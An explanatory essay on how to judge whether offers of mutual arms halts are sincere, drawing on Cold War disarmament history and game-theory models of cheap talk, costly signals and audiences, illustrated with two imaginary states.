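# Can offers of mutual withdrawal or pause be insincere moves in arms control?

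## What makes an offer to halt or withdraw insincere

Arms control covers the agreements by which rival states limit their weapons and forces. In many proposals, a government offers to stop building or testing a weapon, or to pull back its troops, if a rival does the same. Rivals have often dismissed such offers as bluffs, delaying tactics or traps, and proposals to pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence now face the same charge. The charge concerns intent, which outsiders rarely see directly. Judging it requires defining what a government must have wanted for its offer to count as insincere.

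Suppose two neighbouring states, Norra and Sessen, are each building missile submarines. Norra's president announces that Norra will stop for five years if Sessen does too and each country lets the other's inspectors into its shipyards. Sessen has never let a foreigner into its yards, and its foreign minister calls the offer a stunt.

No one can tell from the text of the offer whether he is right, because Norra's president would publish the same words in each of three cases. She may want the halt because the submarines are ruining her budget. She may want it but doubt that Sessen will ever admit inspectors. Or she may not want a halt at all, and be counting on Sessen to refuse so that parliament will approve next year's submarine funding.

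### Wanting a yes and expecting one

An offer is insincere if its maker does not want it carried out as stated. The maker may expect the other side to accept or refuse, whether or not the offer is sincere, so there are four possible cases.

| | Maker expects a yes | Maker expects a no |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker wants the offer carried out** | Hopeful offer | Long shot |
| **Maker does not want it carried out** | Offer meant to be accepted and broken | Offer made to be refused |

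Most disputes concern the right-hand column. A long shot and an offer made to be refused look alike from outside, and both usually end in refusal. If the rival unexpectedly agreed, a side making a long shot would start carrying out the offer, while a side that wanted a refusal would look for a way out. An official's memo predicting rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, since it is consistent with both kinds of offer.

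In the lower left cell, Norra signs and Sessen stops building, but Norra goes on building under a covered dock. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) recounts that Germany and Japan both cheated on the naval limits they accepted between the world wars. Later cheating does not by itself show that a government planned to cheat when it made or accepted the offer, because its leaders may have changed their minds or been replaced since then.

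Someone who makes an offer to gain time would rather prolong the discussion than have the offer accepted or refused. Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, built an experiment around this situation. They had 38 students negotiate online for a week on behalf of either a high-tech company or a government agency. Half the students on the company side could earn more by failing to agree, because the agency's director was about to leave and the successor would probably be softer. But these students also had to avoid an open breakdown, which would send the agency to a competitor, the worst result for the company. They obstructed the talks while appearing to cooperate, although nobody had told them which tactics to use.

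Failure to reach agreement is little proof that an offer was insincere. In *Words of War*, a study of negotiation during wars, the political scientist Eric Min defines sincerity by the parties' intentions in a particular round of talks, rather than as a trait of the negotiators. During the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, for example, envoys met in July 1919 and reached no final agreement, yet both sides wanted to meet again in secret the next month. Min reads this as a sign that neither was exploiting the talks. Thirteen months later in Minsk, during the battle for Warsaw, both delegations set conditions that they expected the other to reject. The secrecy of the 1919 talks is good evidence that neither side was trying to impress an audience, but weaker evidence that neither was stalling, since stalling works as well in private.

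### Negotiating for side effects

A government may want to negotiate without wanting an agreement. Fred Iklé, an American scholar of strategy, examined this in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), drawing on the diplomatic record and interviews with more than fifty diplomats, most of them American or European. His term "side-effects", which *Words of War* adopts, covers anything talks produce other than agreement, such as extra time, publicity or divisions among the rival's allies.

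Iklé argues that governments hesitate to refuse talks, even when an agreement is unlikely or unwelcome, because refusing could lose them the good will of their own parliament, the public in allied countries or other governments. These audiences often have only a vague idea of what negotiating involves or how it bears on the dispute, so they praise or blame a government according to whether it attends. A government that wants their approval therefore values negotiating as a ceremony to be performed correctly.

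Min adds an account of how a side can gain from insincere talks. Each side compares any deal with its fallback, meaning what it can expect if talks fail. Sincere negotiators talk to avoid their fallback, while insincere ones talk to improve it, for instance by re-equipping an army or shifting the blame for the next round of fighting. His theory also predicts that pressure from outside powers will produce more talks of both sorts, because a government does not look weak when it talks at the urging of others. If that is right, a burst of offers under public pressure gives little indication of how many are sincere.

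An offer can still be sincere if it brings the person making it other benefits. A president who badly wants a halt will also enjoy the applause for proposing one. Her offer is sincere if she would give up the applause, or the extra time, to get the halt.

### The joker

Iklé explains why governments negotiate, and Joseph Nogee, a political scientist who had written his doctorate on disarmament, tried to explain what they propose. In *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960), he asked why Washington and Moscow had kept negotiating for fourteen years when neither could accept the other's basic terms on inspection. He attributed it chiefly to public opinion, and rejected the easier answers that the leaders were deluding themselves or coldly deceiving everyone else. After Hiroshima, and again after the first hydrogen bomb tests, people across the world wanted these weapons gone, and neither government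 could risk seeming opposed. He and John Spanier developed the theme in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), and in its subtitle they called the contest "Soviet-American gamesmanship".

Nogee describes a game in which each side tries to reject the other's plan without appearing to wreck the talks. Each side offers a package of popular proposals with at least one feature the other cannot accept, which Nogee calls the joker. The other side has to reject the whole package, and the proposer then accuses it of opposing disarmament itself. The joker also explains why the two sides kept narrowing their differences without ever agreeing. A side could safely concede a point once it had a new joker ready.

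The talks on troop numbers are an example. In 1952 the Western powers proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men for the largest armies. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted almost exactly those figures, on condition that states close their military bases on foreign soil, which would have meant the end of NATO. When Soviet delegates pressed for the same figures again in 1956, the United States rejected them and proposed 2.5 million instead. The Soviet Union accepted 2.5 million in 1957 but asked for a second stage at 1.5 million, which in Nogee's reading only postponed the demand that NATO dissolve. The United States tied any deeper cuts to progress on political disputes.

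Nogee found jokers in American plans too. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, required the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violators. He thought the demand unnecessary, since the Western powers could have acted against a violator in self-defence anyway. In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to international control posts on its territory to police a ban on nuclear tests. The United States accepted the idea in principle, then added a demand for a verified end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, which it knew Moscow would find hard to meet.

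A joker, a clause the other side is bound to reject, does not by itself prove that an offer is insincere. Nogee allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points and others left over from disputes inside a bureaucracy. He insisted only that they served to prevent agreement, whereas insincerity depends on what the proposer intended. Norra's demand for inspectors is ambiguous in the same way, because Sessen will never accept it but Norra could not otherwise tell whether Sessen had stopped. One partial test is whether the proposer drops the clause once the rest of the deal is nearly agreed. Washington formally gave up its condition on weapons material early in 1959, which fits a bargaining point better than an attempt to block agreement, but it never offered to give up its demand on the veto. Nogee's wider claim, that every plan from either side contained a joker, rests on three worked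 examples and a summary. He also thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals because Moscow opposed inspection more strongly, but he judged this from the negotiating record, without access to Soviet files.

### Motives

The most common motive is to win over an audience. New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* says talks can show people at home and abroad that a government has "gone the extra mile" before it turns to other means. Richard Ned Lebow, whose work on crises *Words of War* summarises, described leaders already set on war who make proposals moderate enough to seem fair but certain to fail. Min describes a case from late October 1948, when Israeli diplomats helped draft a Security Council resolution that, by his account, told the armies in Palestine to return to earlier lines. Israel was gaining ground at the time. Its delegation expected the Arab states to refuse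 and take the blame, and they did refuse.

The side that receives an offer, like the side that makes it, can use it to buy time. In October 1962, after Chinese troops had overrun Indian posts on the disputed border, Beijing proposed an agreement to end the fighting. Min writes that India's government spent weeks asking for technical clarifications and then resumed the war with remobilised troops.

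The wish to freeze an advantage, by contrast, usually goes with a sincere offer, since a state that is ahead may want very much to stop the race where it stands. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage as one of three long-standing aims of arms control, along with disarmament and stability, and cites the interwar naval ratio of ten to six that Britain and the United States imposed on Japan. The essay warns against dismissing this aim as a cynical ploy, because people who believe that aggressive states cause wars have a coherent reason to want peaceful states to be stronger. The Baruch Plan would also have frozen an advantage. Nogee observed that if Moscow had accepted it, the Soviet Union could never have done the research needed for a bomb, while the United States would have kept the knowledge. A rival may be right that the proposer wants a halt only because it is ahead, and that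 is a good reason to refuse, but it is not evidence that the proposer doesn't want the halt.

Governments sometimes make offers to divide a rival's allies. Davis (1986), an American naval captain, described the Geneva talks of the time as theatre in *Nuclear Arms Control*, a paper for a State Department seminar. In his account, Moscow made proposals that pleased some Western governments and repelled others, then accused the reluctant ones of bad faith in front of their own voters. Washington, he thought, used the talks to soothe Western publics who wanted agreements but did not trust the Soviet Union to keep them. He wrote that each side publicly made proposals it knew the other would refuse.

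The last motive is to prevent cuts at home. In the 1970s several NATO governments wanted to shrink their armies, and Washington feared having to make up the difference. It suggested that the alliance negotiate reductions with the Warsaw Pact instead, because a government can hardly cut troops unilaterally when it is about to bargain over them. Min goes further, saying that both superpowers meant these talks to languish. This claim about what officials wanted needs support from their papers.

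### Governments of two minds

The Norra example treats the president's intentions as the whole government's, but officials in a real government can intend different things by the same offer. Suppose that Norra's finance minister drafted the offer hoping Sessen would accept it, while the head of the navy consented only after adding the demand for inspectors, confident that Sessen would never let them in. The same offer is then a long shot for the minister and made to be refused for the navy chief. A joker can therefore enter a proposal as a condition of one department's consent, without anyone at the top having decided to deceive.

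Davis thought leaders in both capitals were in this position. Each had some supporters who wanted an agreement and others who opposed one, and would have to use up a lot of political influence to satisfy both. He cited Khrushchev's removal as proof that Soviet leaders, too, could suffer for losing their backers. On the American side, Peace Magazine's review of *Deadly Gambits*, Strobe Talbott's history of arms control under Ronald Reagan, describes months of infighting that continued even after Washington had settled on the "zero option", its proposal to abolish a class of missiles. Paul Nitze, the administration's negotiator, went well beyond his instructions and worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart.

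An offer can lead to a treaty even when its supporters have mixed motives. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the coalition behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 included some people who wanted disarmament, some who wanted stability and some who wanted an American advantage, and the Nixon administration still concluded the treaty. Intentions can also change during a negotiation. Glozman and colleagues point out that a negotiator who is stalling may become sincere after receiving an unexpectedly good offer, and that a sincere negotiator may discover that they can gain more by delaying.

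To judge a divided government's offer, then, we can ask who would have decided what to do if the other side had accepted. If those people meant to block the agreement, the offer was insincere, whatever its drafters hoped. Sometimes the question has no answer, because the other side never accepted and nobody had to decide. Nogee doubted whether Congress would have gone along with the Baruch Plan if Moscow had accepted it.

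### What evidence can show about intent

Game theory can show when a government could gain from an insincere offer, but not what a particular government wanted. It distinguishes cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice and binds nobody, from costly signals, which would require too great a sacrifice from a bluffer.

The best evidence of whether an offer was sincere is in government archives, which can show what officials told one another they hoped would happen and whether they had planned for acceptance. Even private papers can mislead, since an official may call an offer a bluff to sell it to sceptical colleagues. Access to archives is also uneven. Davis noted in 1986 that nobody in the West had access to the Politburo's deliberations, and historians in 2018 were still short of Soviet documents. Proven American bluffs may outnumber Soviet ones partly because American files are easier to access.

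In experiments, researchers assign the motives themselves, so they know who is bluffing and can watch how the other side reacts. But the experiments are removed from real diplomacy, because students bargaining over an invented company have no parliament or army to consider.

Public records contain the words of an offer, its timing and what the proposer did next. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished one series of tests, and an American series was about to begin. Nogee did not think this was a coincidence. The timing shows that Moscow chose a moment when it had little to lose by stopping, but a government that sincerely wanted a test ban could have chosen the same moment.

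## Why an offer that costs nothing reveals little

Suppose one government wants both sides to stop building submarines, and another wants only its rival to stop. Each would gain if its rival stopped, so each might propose a mutual halt. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows that the rival usually learns very little from such a proposal if it is only cheap talk.

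The theory is useful here because an arms race mixes conflict with common interest. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) called most interesting international conflicts "variable-sum games", in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Both sides can lose by racing and gain by stopping. Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister writing a book on disarmament, admitted he had always thought of conflict and common interest as separable until he read Schelling's book. Schelling also warned that the theory assumes players who calculate their advantage consistently, so its results may be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it.

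### Two pictures of an arms race

Norra and Sessen, the two imaginary neighbours building missile submarines, must each decide whether to stop or keep building without seeing the other's decision. Each cell in the tables below gives the outcome's value to Norra, then its value to Sessen. The numbers come from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), an economics survey of what costless messages can achieve.

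The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Sessen stops | Sessen builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Norra stops** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Norra builds** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Sessen stops, Norra gets 8 by building and 7 by stopping. If Sessen builds, Norra gets 6 by building and 5 by stopping. Norra therefore does better by building, whatever Sessen does, and the same is true for Sessen. So both build and get 6, although each would get 7 if both stopped. A government in this situation may sincerely want an enforced halt, since 7 is better than 6, but it would still break a halt without enforcement.

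The second table shows a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch rabbits alone.

| | Sessen stops | Sessen builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Norra stops** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Norra builds** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here Norra would rather stop if Sessen stops, because 9 is better than 8. But if Norra stops and Sessen does not, Norra gets nothing, whereas building guarantees it at least 7. Suppose Norra thinks that Sessen will stop with probability p. Stopping is then worth 9p to Norra on average, and building is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Stopping is better only if p is greater than 7/8, so Norra will build submarines unless it is almost 90% sure that Sessen will stop, even though it would prefer that both stop.

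The two tables differ in whether a government prefers that both sides halt or that only its rival does. That preference is private, and rivals constantly argue about it. A hawk in Sessen who says that Norra will cheat is claiming that Norra has the payoffs in the first table.

### Aumann's example

Awaya and Krishna (2019) call it a standard result that communication before play has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann used the payoffs in the second table to argue that talk doesn't work in the stag hunt either, even though both sides want the same outcome and only have to reassure each other.

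Suppose Norra has secretly decided to build. It will get 8 if Sessen stops and 7 if Sessen builds, so it wants Sessen to stop. If Norra has instead decided to stop, it will get 9 if Sessen stops and 0 if Sessen builds, so it wants Sessen to stop even more. If saying "I will stop" makes Sessen any more likely to stop, Norra will say it in both cases. Sessen can work this out, so it learns nothing from the statement. Aumann applied the same argument to agreements. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* quotes his conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

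Farrell and Rabin separate two questions that this argument combines. A statement about one's own plans is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will stop" fails both tests, because Norra would still build if Sessen believed it. In the stag hunt, the statement is self-committing, because Norra would stop if it expected Sessen to stop. But it is not self-signalling, because Norra would want Sessen to believe it even if Norra meant to build.

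Some cheap talk is credible. Farrell and Rabin describe a firm with one demanding job and one easy job, and an applicant who would be unhappy in the wrong one. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the firm can take her word for it. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it however able she is, her claim becomes uninformative, though it is just as easy to make. The credibility of cheap talk therefore depends on whether the speaker would suffer if the listener believed something false. A state that proposes a halt is usually like the applicant in the second case, because it gains from a rival's mistaken trust.

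Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but doubted his conclusion, and suspected that two hunters who talked would often end up hunting the stag. Laboratory tests have since given Aumann some support, among them Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*

### "You cut yours, and I'll cut mine"

Real arms races last for years, so each side can respond to what the other has done. Farrell and Rabin consider a commercial version, in which one of two competing firms says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They interpret this as an offer to hold back as long as the other firm does, and to return to full production as soon as it cheats. A conditional pause, in which a government promises to stop only if named rivals do, has the same structure.

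Suppose Norra and Sessen face the prisoner's dilemma again every year. While both keep the halt, each gets 7 a year. If Norra cheats, it gets 8 in the first year, but Sessen then resumes building and both get 6 a year. Cheating therefore gains Norra 1 in the first year and loses it 1 in every later year. If Norra cares enough about the future, it will keep its word, so its offer is self-committing, even though a promise to stop was not when they chose only once.

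The offer is still not self-signalling. A Norra that planned to cheat from the start would get 8 in the first year and 6 every year after, against 6 every year without the offer, so it would still want Sessen to accept. Farrell and Rabin add an exception. If a broken bargain left the cheat much worse off than no bargain at all, only a sincere party would want to propose one. Suppose betrayal would so alarm Sessen that the race resumed at double speed and was worth only 4 a year to Norra. Norra would then gain 2 in the first year by cheating and lose 2 every year after. Its offer would be more believable, provided Sessen could be sure of noticing the cheating and was known to react that strongly.

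The exception depends on how quickly cheating is discovered. If Norra could build under a covered dock for five years, it would have five years of gains before Sessen responded.

### How small fears can make an arms race certain

The payoff tables assume that each government knows how the other ranks the outcomes. In practice, Sessen may think Norra is probably peaceful but not be sure. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) asked what happens when nearly every government would prefer a mutual halt but none can be certain that the other side would.

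In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses a large amount, d. Building costs a government c, which may include political or moral costs as well as money, and a government that builds alone also gains a small amount, g. Each government knows its own c, which game theorists call its type, but can only guess at the other's. Both know how likely each possible cost is. The cost is always less than d, so every government would rather build than be the only one unarmed. A government whose cost is below g will build even if it is sure that its rival won't. All the others prefer a mutual halt.

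Suppose that d is 10, g is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5% of governments have costs below 0.4 and would build regardless. But a government with a cost of 0.5 now faces a 5% risk of being caught unarmed, an average loss of 0.5 before counting the gain it might make by building alone, so it will build too. A government that thinks its rival will build with probability p does better by building whenever c is less than (1 − p)g + pd. With p at 5%, that covers every government with a cost below 0.88, or 11% of governments. With p at 11%, it covers 18%. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

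Every government ends up building, although 95% of them would have preferred that nobody did. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, however small the gain g, this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. Political scientists had already described how mutual fear can drive arms races. One of them, Robert Jervis, partly blamed leaders' irrationality, but in this model the arms race happens even though leaders make no mistakes.

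The result depends on how costs are spread across governments. Suppose every government with a cost below c builds, and let F(c) be the share of governments in that group. A government whose cost is exactly c then expects to lose about F(c) × d by staying unarmed, and it pays c to build. If F(c) × d is at least as large as c at every level of c, the fear never stops spreading. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. In the example, d is 10 and half of all governments have costs below 4, so the expected loss at that level is 5 and the condition holds there. If only a tenth of governments had costs below 4, the expected loss would be about 1. A government with a cost of 4 would not build, and the race would stop spreading before it reached the most reluctant governments.

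The fear also has to be mutual to prevent a halt. If everyone knew one government's true cost, and that cost was not too low, a halt would again be possible whenever the other government wanted one too. Anything that shows outsiders what one side really wants can therefore help both, even if the other side's aims stay hidden.

### What talk can still do

Baliga and Sjöström then let each government declare itself a dove or a hawk before choosing whether to arm. The declarations carry no penalty and bind no one. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it seems that all of them would call themselves doves and the word would mean nothing. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the declarations cannot simply separate aggressive governments from peaceful ones. A government that called itself a hawk would frighten its rival into arming, so the most aggressive governments would call themselves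 doves instead.

They found a less obvious pattern that is self-consistent, in which the governments in the middle call themselves hawks and those at both ends call themselves doves. The table below applies their equations to the earlier example, with g reduced to 0.032, so that only 0.4% of governments would build regardless.

| Type of government | Cost of building | Share of all governments | What it says | What it does |
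|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.80 | 10% | "Dove" | Builds whatever it hears |
| Fairly tough | 0.80 to 1.08 | 3% | "Hawk" | Stops only if the other also says "hawk" |
| Normal | Above 1.08 | 87% | "Dove" | Stops only if the other also says "dove" |

A very tough government has decided to build, so it mostly wants to keep its rival unarmed. It poses as a dove because most governments stop building only for a dove. A normal government also wants its rival unarmed and finds arming expensive, so it says "dove" too and accepts a small risk of betrayal. A fairly tough government most wants to match whatever the other side does. It dislikes that risk, and it gains too little from building to pose as a dove. It says "hawk" because it can then predict that every government will build except another fairly tough one. When both governments say "hawk," each knows that the other is not one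 of the very toughest, and both stop.

Every pair of governments in this example would end up in an arms race without talk, but when they can talk, both sides stop in about 75% of pairs. In roughly 17%, one side builds alone after promising peace, and in the remaining 8%, both build. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a mutual halt approaches certainty as governments that would build regardless become rarer. They also show that every type of government does better on average with talk than without it.

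This is consistent with Aumann. A normal government and a very tough one both say "dove" every time, so hearing the word leaves the odds between them at about 87 to 10, and Sessen still can't tell whether "dove" is sincere. It learns only that Norra is not in the middle group. Ruling out that group matters because fear spread through it from the toughest governments to the mildest. Sessen trusts Norra mainly because it already thought that very tough governments were rare. In Aumann's example, both players' payoffs are known from the start, so talk can't reveal anything about their preferences.

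In the example, 10% of governments say "dove" and then build, although only 0.4% would build if they were sure the other side would not. The rest of that 10% would prefer a mutual halt to an arms race, but arming costs them little and they do not trust their rival enough to risk stopping. Baliga and Sjöström show that whenever talk prevents any arms races, the most aggressive governments must sometimes arm against a peaceful rival, because they would never willingly reveal that they are aggressive.

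It is uncertain how far this applies to real negotiations. The same model has other equilibria, including one in which both sides ignore everything they hear, and two governments cannot work out from the model which one they are in. Baliga and Sjöström treat each country as a single decision-maker who chooses once, and they say that talk does not help if striking first brings a large advantage. Their result shows that an offer that costs nothing can be worth making and answering, but the listener still needs other grounds for thinking that the proposer is probably not one of the toughest.

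Talk may also matter in crises, where governments make threats as well as offers. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models disputes in which a threatened state can give in, stand firm, build arms, change allies or strike first. In this model, an adversary's costless statements can change what the threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions.

### Offers made before an audience

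The discussion so far has considered only how the rival reads an offer. Many offers to halt are also aimed at an audience, as Nogee's jokers were. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, model when this tactic benefits the side making the offer.

Their example is the American Congress, which sends a bill to a president who must sign or veto it while voters watch. Congress knows exactly what the president wants, but voters are unsure whether he is a moderate like them or an extremist. Congress wants them to think he is an extremist, perhaps because another party controls the presidency. So it sometimes writes a bill it knows he will veto, even though both would have preferred an available compromise to existing law.

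*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) sets out a simpler version of the model, in which vetoes occur only in one kind of equilibrium. In that equilibrium, Congress sends a moderate president a bill he will sign, but sends an extremist a bill he will veto. Voters who see a veto correctly conclude that the president is an extremist. An audience can thus learn something true about the side that refuses an offer, even when the other side wanted it to be refused.

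The tactic works only under certain conditions:

- The audience must be unsure about the responder. If voters already know what the president wants, a veto teaches them nothing.
- It is most attractive when the audience thinks too well of the responder, because a refusal then does the most damage.
- The proposer must care less than the responder about the issue itself. Otherwise it would take the compromise. But if it cares far less, its proposals stop being a credible sign of what the responder is like.

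Cameron and McCarty also expect more of these vetoes in election years, when both sides put more weight on public opinion.

Suppose neighbouring governments believe Sessen is peaceful, but Norra's intelligence service knows it is not. Norra's president can propose a halt that any peaceful state would accept. Sessen's refusal would then show those governments that it is not peaceful. She gives up little by making the offer if she already doubted that a halt was possible.

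A foreign audience, however, may find a refusal harder to interpret than the voters in the model do. Sessen might refuse inspectors because it is planning an attack, or because it has always been secretive and fears spying. If outsiders can't tell these motives apart, a refusal will damage a peaceful but secretive Sessen as much as an aggressive one, and Norra can gain by choosing terms that Sessen is likely to refuse out of secrecy.

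Groseclose and McCarty tested their model's prediction that presidents lose public support when they veto bills. Using data from 1956 to 1992, they found that a president's approval fell by about two percentage points after he vetoed a major bill, roughly twice the effect of a one-point fall in GDP. This supports the claim that refusing an offer in public can lose a leader support. It doesn't show that Congress wanted the vetoes, since voters might also punish a president for vetoing a bill that Congress sincerely hoped he would sign. Groseclose and McCarty suggest that leaders in international negotiations face similar audiences at home, but they did not measure how a refusal changes opinion in other countries.

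### When a bluff is worth the risk

Someone who makes an offer hoping it will be refused risks having it accepted. Suppose that Norra's president does not want a halt. If Sessen refuses her offer, she gains public approval and votes for the navy's budget, worth 2 in total. If Sessen accepts, she loses 5, because she must either stop building or back out publicly. Making no offer is worth 0. If Sessen accepts with probability a, her average result is 2(1 − a) − 5a = 2 − 7a. Bluffing is therefore better for her than making no offer as long as a is less than 2/7, or about 29%.

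At a 10% chance of acceptance, she can expect to gain 1.3, and at 40% she can expect to lose 0.8. More generally, she can expect to gain from the bluff while the chance of acceptance is below the gain from refusal divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from acceptance. If she would lose 18 from an acceptance instead of 5, this limit falls to 10%. If a vague clause would let her back out of an accepted offer and lose only 1, it rises to 67%, and she could risk the offer even if Sessen would probably agree. An outsider can therefore learn something from how hard it would be for the proposer to back out. Costly signals go further because the proposer loses something whatever the answer is.

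Sincere offers can also be unlikely to succeed, so a low chance of acceptance does not prove a bluff. The odds are more useful as evidence when acceptance was likely. If a proposer had good reason to expect a yes and no easy way out, she probably was not counting on a refusal, though she might still have meant to accept the halt and then break it.

Sessen can test the offer by accepting it, either outright or on conditions that Norra could easily meet if it were sincere. Accepting would embarrass Norra if it was counting on a refusal. But accepting would be dangerous if Norra wanted Sessen to stop building while Norra continued in secret. Before dismantling anything, Sessen would need a way to check that Norra had stopped.

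### What a proposer gains from a freeze

A wish to freeze an advantage is compatible with a sincere offer, and so is a laggard's wish to stop falling further behind.

Suppose Norra has twelve submarines and Sessen has eight. If Norra builds one a year and Sessen builds two, Sessen will draw level in four years, so Norra has an excellent reason to want a freeze now, and would want Sessen to comply fully. If the building rates are reversed, Norra's lead will grow every year, and Sessen has good reason to propose a freeze while it is only four submarines behind. In either case, the proposer can benefit without cheating.

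Sessen might also propose a freeze so that it could catch up while Norra stopped building. If it secretly kept building one submarine a year, it would draw level after four years. This offer is insincere because Sessen does not want it carried out as stated. Unlike the sincere laggard in the previous case, which gains because both sides stop, Sessen would gain because only Norra stopped.

Farrell and Rabin's first test is another reason not to treat self-interest as proof of bad faith. A promise is self-committing only if the speaker would want to keep it once the other side believed it. If Norra gained nothing from a mutual freeze, it would have no reason of its own to honour one, and Sessen should trust its offer less. Even if Norra would benefit from the freeze, Sessen still needs to know whether Norra would benefit more by breaking it.

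Baliga and Sjöström give two examples from the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Britain had the larger fleet and stood to keep its lead. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless describe Britain as acting like a sincere dove, willing to hold back unless Germany appeared hostile. Their evidence for this is Churchill's own later account, in which he had good reason to present himself well.

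In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Britain would keep its lead if Germany complied, and British leaders thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking. Baliga and Sjöström class Hitler as an insincere dove who signed treaties he did not intend to respect. They quote his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who boasted in 1940 that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was well armed. Goebbels was speaking after the early victories and may have made the plan sound tidier than it was, but he was describing the regime's intentions as an insider, and Britain could not have learned those intentions from the terms of the 1935 agreement.

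## What can make an offer to stop believable

A government that plans to cheat can announce a halt as easily as one that plans to keep it, so a sincere government needs a costly signal to set itself apart. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the American political scientist Andrew Kydd, works out how large that signal needs to be. Kydd developed the idea in a 2005 book.

### A first step of the right size

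In Kydd's model, a government is either willing or unwilling to stop. A willing government prefers a mutual halt to building while its rival stops, as in the stag hunt, and an unwilling one has the opposite preference, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two governments face each other twice, first over a minor issue and then over the main one. Each estimates the chance that the other is willing, and Kydd calls this estimate trust. Both times, they choose simultaneously whether to stop or build.

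Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give these payoffs for the main issue.

| Outcome | Value to a willing government | Value to an unwilling government |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2 | 1 |
| It builds, its rival stops | 1 | 2 |
| Both build | 0 | 0 |
| It stops, its rival builds | −1 | −1 |

Each payoff on the minor issue equals the main-issue payoff times the size of the step. If Norra and Sessen's main issue is submarines, they might first consider a halt to patrol boats. A step size of 0.2 would mean patrol boats matter a fifth as much as submarines.

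Suppose each government thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is willing. Each expects a willing rival to stop building patrol boats and an unwilling one to keep building them. A willing government will then stop building submarines only if its rival stopped building patrol boats. The next table shows what Norra can expect over both rounds.

| Size of first step | Willing Norra stops first | Willing Norra builds | Unwilling Norra stops first | Unwilling Norra builds |
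|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.45** | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | **0.35** | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.30** |
| 2 | 0.00 | **0.50** | −0.50 | **1.00** |

If the sacrifice is 0.2, even an unwilling Norra does better by giving up patrol boats, because doing so may persuade Sessen to give up submarines. Sessen therefore can't treat the step as proof that Norra is willing. If the sacrifice is 2, even a willing Norra does not dare to stop. Of the three sizes, only 0.6 lets Sessen tell which type Norra is, because a willing Norra stops and an unwilling one builds.

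With these payoffs and trust t below one half, the step works if its size is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range is 0.5 to 1 at 25% trust and 0.20 to 0.25 at 10%. A suitable step exists however little the two sides trust each other, but when they trust each other less, the step must be smaller and the range of sizes that work is narrower.

In Kydd's model, willing and unwilling governments lose equally if a rival takes advantage of them, but only an unwilling government gives up a gain by not taking advantage of its rival. A willing government will therefore accept a little more risk than an unwilling one to reach a mutual halt. Kydd used the model to discuss how Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced Soviet troop cuts in 1988, tried to reassure the West. Choosing a first step is harder for real governments than for the players in the model, who know exactly how much their rivals trust them.

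### How far a pause should change a rival's mind

Real signals rarely distinguish sincere offers from insincere ones perfectly. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much an imperfect signal should change our confidence that an offer is sincere.

Suppose Sessen thinks there is a 40% chance that Norra is willing to stop. It also thinks that 80% of willing governments in Norra's position would pause first, compared with 10% of unwilling ones. Out of 100 such governments, 40 would be willing, and 32 of those would pause. Of the 60 unwilling ones, 6 would pause. That makes 38 governments that pause, 32 of them willing, so if Norra pauses, Sessen should raise its estimate from 40% to about 84%.

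If Norra only announces that it would like a halt, the chance that it is willing to halt stays at 40%, because all 100 governments would make the same announcement and 40 of them would be willing.

The result depends on how many unwilling governments would pause too.

| Willing governments that pause | Unwilling governments that pause | Chance Norra is willing if it pauses | Chance Norra is willing if it doesn't |
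|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 84% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% | 57% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 1% | 93% | 35% |

In the third row, a government gives up so little by pausing that both types do it equally often, and Sessen learns nothing from a pause. In the last row, pausing is so risky that few willing governments attempt it. A pause would then be excellent evidence of willingness, but Sessen would learn very little from the absence of one.

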